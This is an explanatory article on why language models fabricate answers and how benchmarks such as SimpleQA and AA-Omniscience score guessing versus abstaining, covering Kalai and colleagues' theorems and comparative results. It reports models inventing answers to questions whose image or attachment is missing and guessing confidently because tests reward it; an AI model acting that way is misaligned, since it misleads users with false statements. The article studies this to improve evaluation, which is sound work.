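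OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which a newer model did worse than an older one. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and counted how often its reasoning models still attempted an answer. GPT-5.1 attempted one 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 attempted one 89% of the time when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time when the rules were looser, which was still more often than GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes the increase to GPT-5.2 putting the format ahead of abstaining. A model that may output only an integer cannot report that the chart is missing, so an application that needs a number should also define a reply for missing input.

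More recent results are better. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude models on 500 prompts with something missing, such as an attachment the user mentioned but did not include, an unfilled blank in a template, or an earlier conversation that never happened. Claude Mythos Preview invented the missing material least often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report, gives its rate of avoiding this as 93.8%, compared with 80.8% for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had picked prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 tended to fail, which makes that model look worse than it would on ordinary requests. Anthropic did not report a separate figure for missing images.

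## Tests that reward guessing: SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

Most tests of AI models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why chatbots still fabricate answers despite so much work on the problem. They trace fabrication to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They prove that a model will make errors after pretraining even if every statement in that text is true.

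For an earlier version of the paper, which OpenAI published in 2025, the researchers asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof connects two tasks, generating statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half of the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task by checking its own probabilities. It accepts a statement if it would generate it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

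error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is close to zero when possible errors far outnumber valid statements. δ measures calibration in a weaker sense than in earlier sections. It is the gap between the share of the model's output above the 1/E cut-off and the share of the source text above it.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake in judging, accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. Each possible error makes up 1/(2E) of the judging task, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/E, so it counts at least twice as much in generation. Valid statements make up half of the judging task, so doubling the share of the task that the model wrongly rejects gives the share of the source text below the cut-off. A calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output there.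 There are only V valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so at most V/E of that output can be valid and the rest must be errors.

A version of the theorem for questions and answers works the same way. Suppose people ask a model for birthdays, and it knows 80% of them and picks a random date for the other 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A random date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so in the judging task the model accepts the dates it knows and rejects all others. It therefore wrongly rejects the right dates for the unfamiliar people, which make up 20% of the valid half, or 10% of the whole task. With δ = 0, the bound on its error rate is

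2 × 10% − 2/364 = 19.5%.

The actual error rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses right once in 365 tries.

Suppose the model replies "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person. It makes no errors, although it still rejects the same correct dates in the judging task. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is no longer calibrated. The source text gives a date for everyone, and only 80% of it is above the cut-off, whereas all of the model's output is. δ is therefore 20%, and the bound falls below zero.

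Pretraining works against this kind of abstention. If a model puts too much or too little of its output above the cut-off, multiplying all the probabilities there by the same factor would reduce its training error, so training tends to correct the amount. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve this. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and, on other questions, abstains exactly as often as the source text does. If the source text abstains on 30% of those questions, the model guesses on the other 70%.

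Calibration in this sense concerns how often a model produces certain kinds of text. A chatbot that declines every question it can't answer isn't calibrated in this sense, but it can still give well-calibrated confidence scores.

### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how often a pretrained model will have to guess. It applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. With a probability of at least 99%,

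error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the data, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues call s the singleton rate.

The rule builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a model's training data mention birthdays ten times: Albert Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two strangers' once each. The two birthdays mentioned only once are called singletons. They make up two of the ten mentions, so about 20% of new mentions would probably concern people who are not in the data. The model has no data on those people's birthdays, and if it is calibrated, it will guess.

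Kalai and colleagues summarise their result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. This is approximately right, but only for large data sets. For a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.0% with 100 million training examples and 7.7% with one million. They also proved that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum. With 100 million examples, the best one would get at most 20.1% wrong.

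The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic. They expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also cite later experiments that largely support the link between singletons, calibration and fabrication.

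The singleton rule fits capital cities well, since they appear often in training data and models rarely get them wrong. It doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, since most publications appear in several places, such as the author's website and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. As a simpler example of a poor model, they describe a type common in the 1980s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that settles it comes too early in the sentence. If both cases are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time.

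These theorems apply to models before post-training, so they do not mean that chatbots must fabricate. Post-training methods such as TruthRL can teach a model to abstain. But developers also want high test scores, which can fall when a model abstains more.

### Why guessing wins

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards, and only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour fabrication, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains some factual errors or hallucinations.

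OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show how accuracy can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini avoided many errors by declining to answer nearly two thirds of the time. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would still put o4-mini ahead, with 20.6% right compared with 16.0%. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right, at 21.8% compared with 20.2%, so its lower score on the ordinary test was due to abstaining rather than knowing less.

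Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more tests for hallucination would change developers' incentives, since such tests seldom appear on the main leaderboards. They propose changing the main tests so that each question states how it will be marked, which they call an open rubric. For example, one question might offer 0.75 points for abstaining, while another might state that only right answers earn credit. A good model that was unsure would abstain on the first question and guess on the second.

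### Asking twice on SimpleQA

To see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce fabrication, Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on four leading models in February 2026. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. This takes three model calls, compared with at least eleven for the original version of semantic entropy.

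The table shows the average points per question that Kalai and colleagues reported without and with the check. The models saw only the question for the first two columns of scores, and also saw the rubric for the last two.

| Model | No penalty, not stated | L = 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
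| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy (the first column of scores) but raised every score in the other three columns. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

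The score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns are enough to work out how many answers of each kind the models gave. The next table shows these counts per 100 questions, again without and with the check.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 47% → 25% |
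| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 45% → 37% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. It worked less well for Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined a third of the questions. About two thirds of Claude's wrong answers passed the check because the model judged its two attempts consistent. Semantic entropy also misses wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

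Open rubrics contributed less to these results than the first table suggests. The check helped at L = 1 whether or not the question mentioned the penalty, so penalising errors was enough to make it worthwhile. Stating the rubric made the difference only when there was no penalty. Abstaining made no sense in that case, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains of 0.01 or 0.02 points therefore came from a second attempt at the question, not from abstention. Still, this comparison supports their broader argument that a system can follow the rubric, guessing when a test rewards it and abstaining when errors are penalised.

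Stating the rubric also raised scores without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most from being told to guess, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding guesses on the plain questions that would often have been right.

The models did not become cautious enough when errors cost more. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But at L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A score is negative when

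share right − L × share wrong < 0,

which happens when more than 1/(1 + L) of the answers given are wrong. So more than 25% of each model's answers were wrong at L = 3, and more than 10% at L = 9. The models were therefore overconfident, or failed to apply the threshold. GPT-5 mini had similar trouble with the size of the payoffs in the I-CALM experiments.

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are more realistic in one respect, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could follow every stated rubric and still guess when a user asks a question without stating a threshold. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not set a penalty for wrong answers. A test could leave the penalty unstated and vary it with the likely harm, to see whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, but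 it would be difficult to agree on how much harm each error would do.

Their three categories of right, wrong and declined also don't cover a reply such as "I would guess 1998", which might be more useful than either a bare answer or a refusal.

### A fixed penalty for every question

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* subtracts a point for every wrong answer, whatever the subject. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the original test from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main result is the net score:

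net score = % right − % wrong.

It can range from −100 to 100, and abstaining on everything earns 0. This is the score at L = 1.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The denominator includes every response that was not fully correct. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were false.

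In the paper that introduced the test in November 2025, only three models earned more points than they lost. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. By September 2026, the top score was 44.

Two models released that month had almost the same net score but behaved very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that this Google model had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate times the share the model did not get right. This is 15% of 50%, or 7.5%, for Argon and 51% of 37%, or 18.9%, for Astra.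 The table also compares them at other penalties. Selective risk here leaves out partly right answers.

| Measure | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Selective risk | 13% | 23% |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 3 | 27.5 | 6.4 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 9 | −17.5 | −106.8 |

The published net scores are 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra, so the rounding in the other figures makes little difference. The two models tie when

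50 − 7.5L = 63 − 18.9L,

or L = 1.14. For a quiz, where errors cost little, Astra is the better choice. If an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Argon is much better. At L = 9, neither is worth using without an additional check. (These figures apply new penalties to answers the models had already given. A model that knew about a higher penalty might have declined more questions.)

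The same arithmetic works for comparing two versions of one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. Their net scores were equal at a penalty of L = 1, and the older model would be ahead at any higher penalty.

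### Why the hallucination rate can mislead

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate at 1%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so this result does not make MiniCPM5-1B a reliable source of facts.

Suppose a model gets one question right and one wrong out of 100, and declines the other 98. Its hallucination rate is 1/99, or about 1%, although half of its answers are false and its net score is zero. A second model gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 8/10, or 80%, although only about 8% of its answers are false and its net score is 82.

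### Version 1.1 and the models of late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions. It removed those that had become too easy and those it had made public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. If a reference answer is false, the test can count a true answer as a fabrication. Publishing questions seems to have had little effect on the results. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions and finds an average difference of 0.2 points.

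Most models scored lower on the new version because it was harder, so results from the two versions are not comparable. For example, the fall in Argon's hallucination rate from 15% on the old version to 4% on the new one does not show that the model had improved.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. About 7% of the answers Carbon gave were false, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 at any penalty above about L = 0.5.

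By this calculation, Carbon would still earn a positive score at L = 9. Without the consistency check, none of the four models in the SimpleQA experiment earned a positive score at L = 9, or even at L = 3. The two tests use different questions, but Carbon's result shows that a leading model can answer more than half the questions in a hard set with few fabrications.

Not all of the newest models follow this approach. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings. Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, in accuracy. With a hallucination rate of 59%, Astra would need 71% accuracy to match Carbon's net score of 54. The most accurate model before that month's releases had reached 68%.

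GPT-6.2 Astra also ranked second on the company's overall Intelligence Index, again behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Carbon. The index combines nine tests, and AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of it, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. A prominent leaderboard therefore includes a test that penalises guessing, as Kalai and colleagues wanted, but a model can still rank near the top with a high hallucination rate.

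Splitting the score this way can also lower a model's total when it gets one more question right. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got about 68 right and 22 wrong, and it declined the other 10 or got them partly right. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22/32 (68.8%) to 22/31 (71.0%), because the denominator shrinks. If the index uses 100% minus the hallucination rate for the second part, the two parts together would fall from 8.36 points to 8.35. The net score would rise by a full point, so using it in the index would avoid the problem.

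Artificial Analysis has also adapted Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to include declining to answer as an option. Kalai and colleagues had criticised the original exam, among other tests, for giving no credit for "I don't know". The adapted version uses only the exam's multiple-choice questions and is part of a separate Artificial Analysis index.

### Beyond short questions

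The questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have short factual answers, which are easier to mark. Longer replies can mix true, false and vague claims, and Kalai and colleagues note that this makes hallucinations hard to define and count. Conversations are also harder to test because earlier turns can change how likely a model is to abstain, as happened with GPT-4o mini in the over-searching experiments.

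Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test with 120 private tasks penalises fabrication in longer work. Three judges compare each document a model writes with the source material, and a document with a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.
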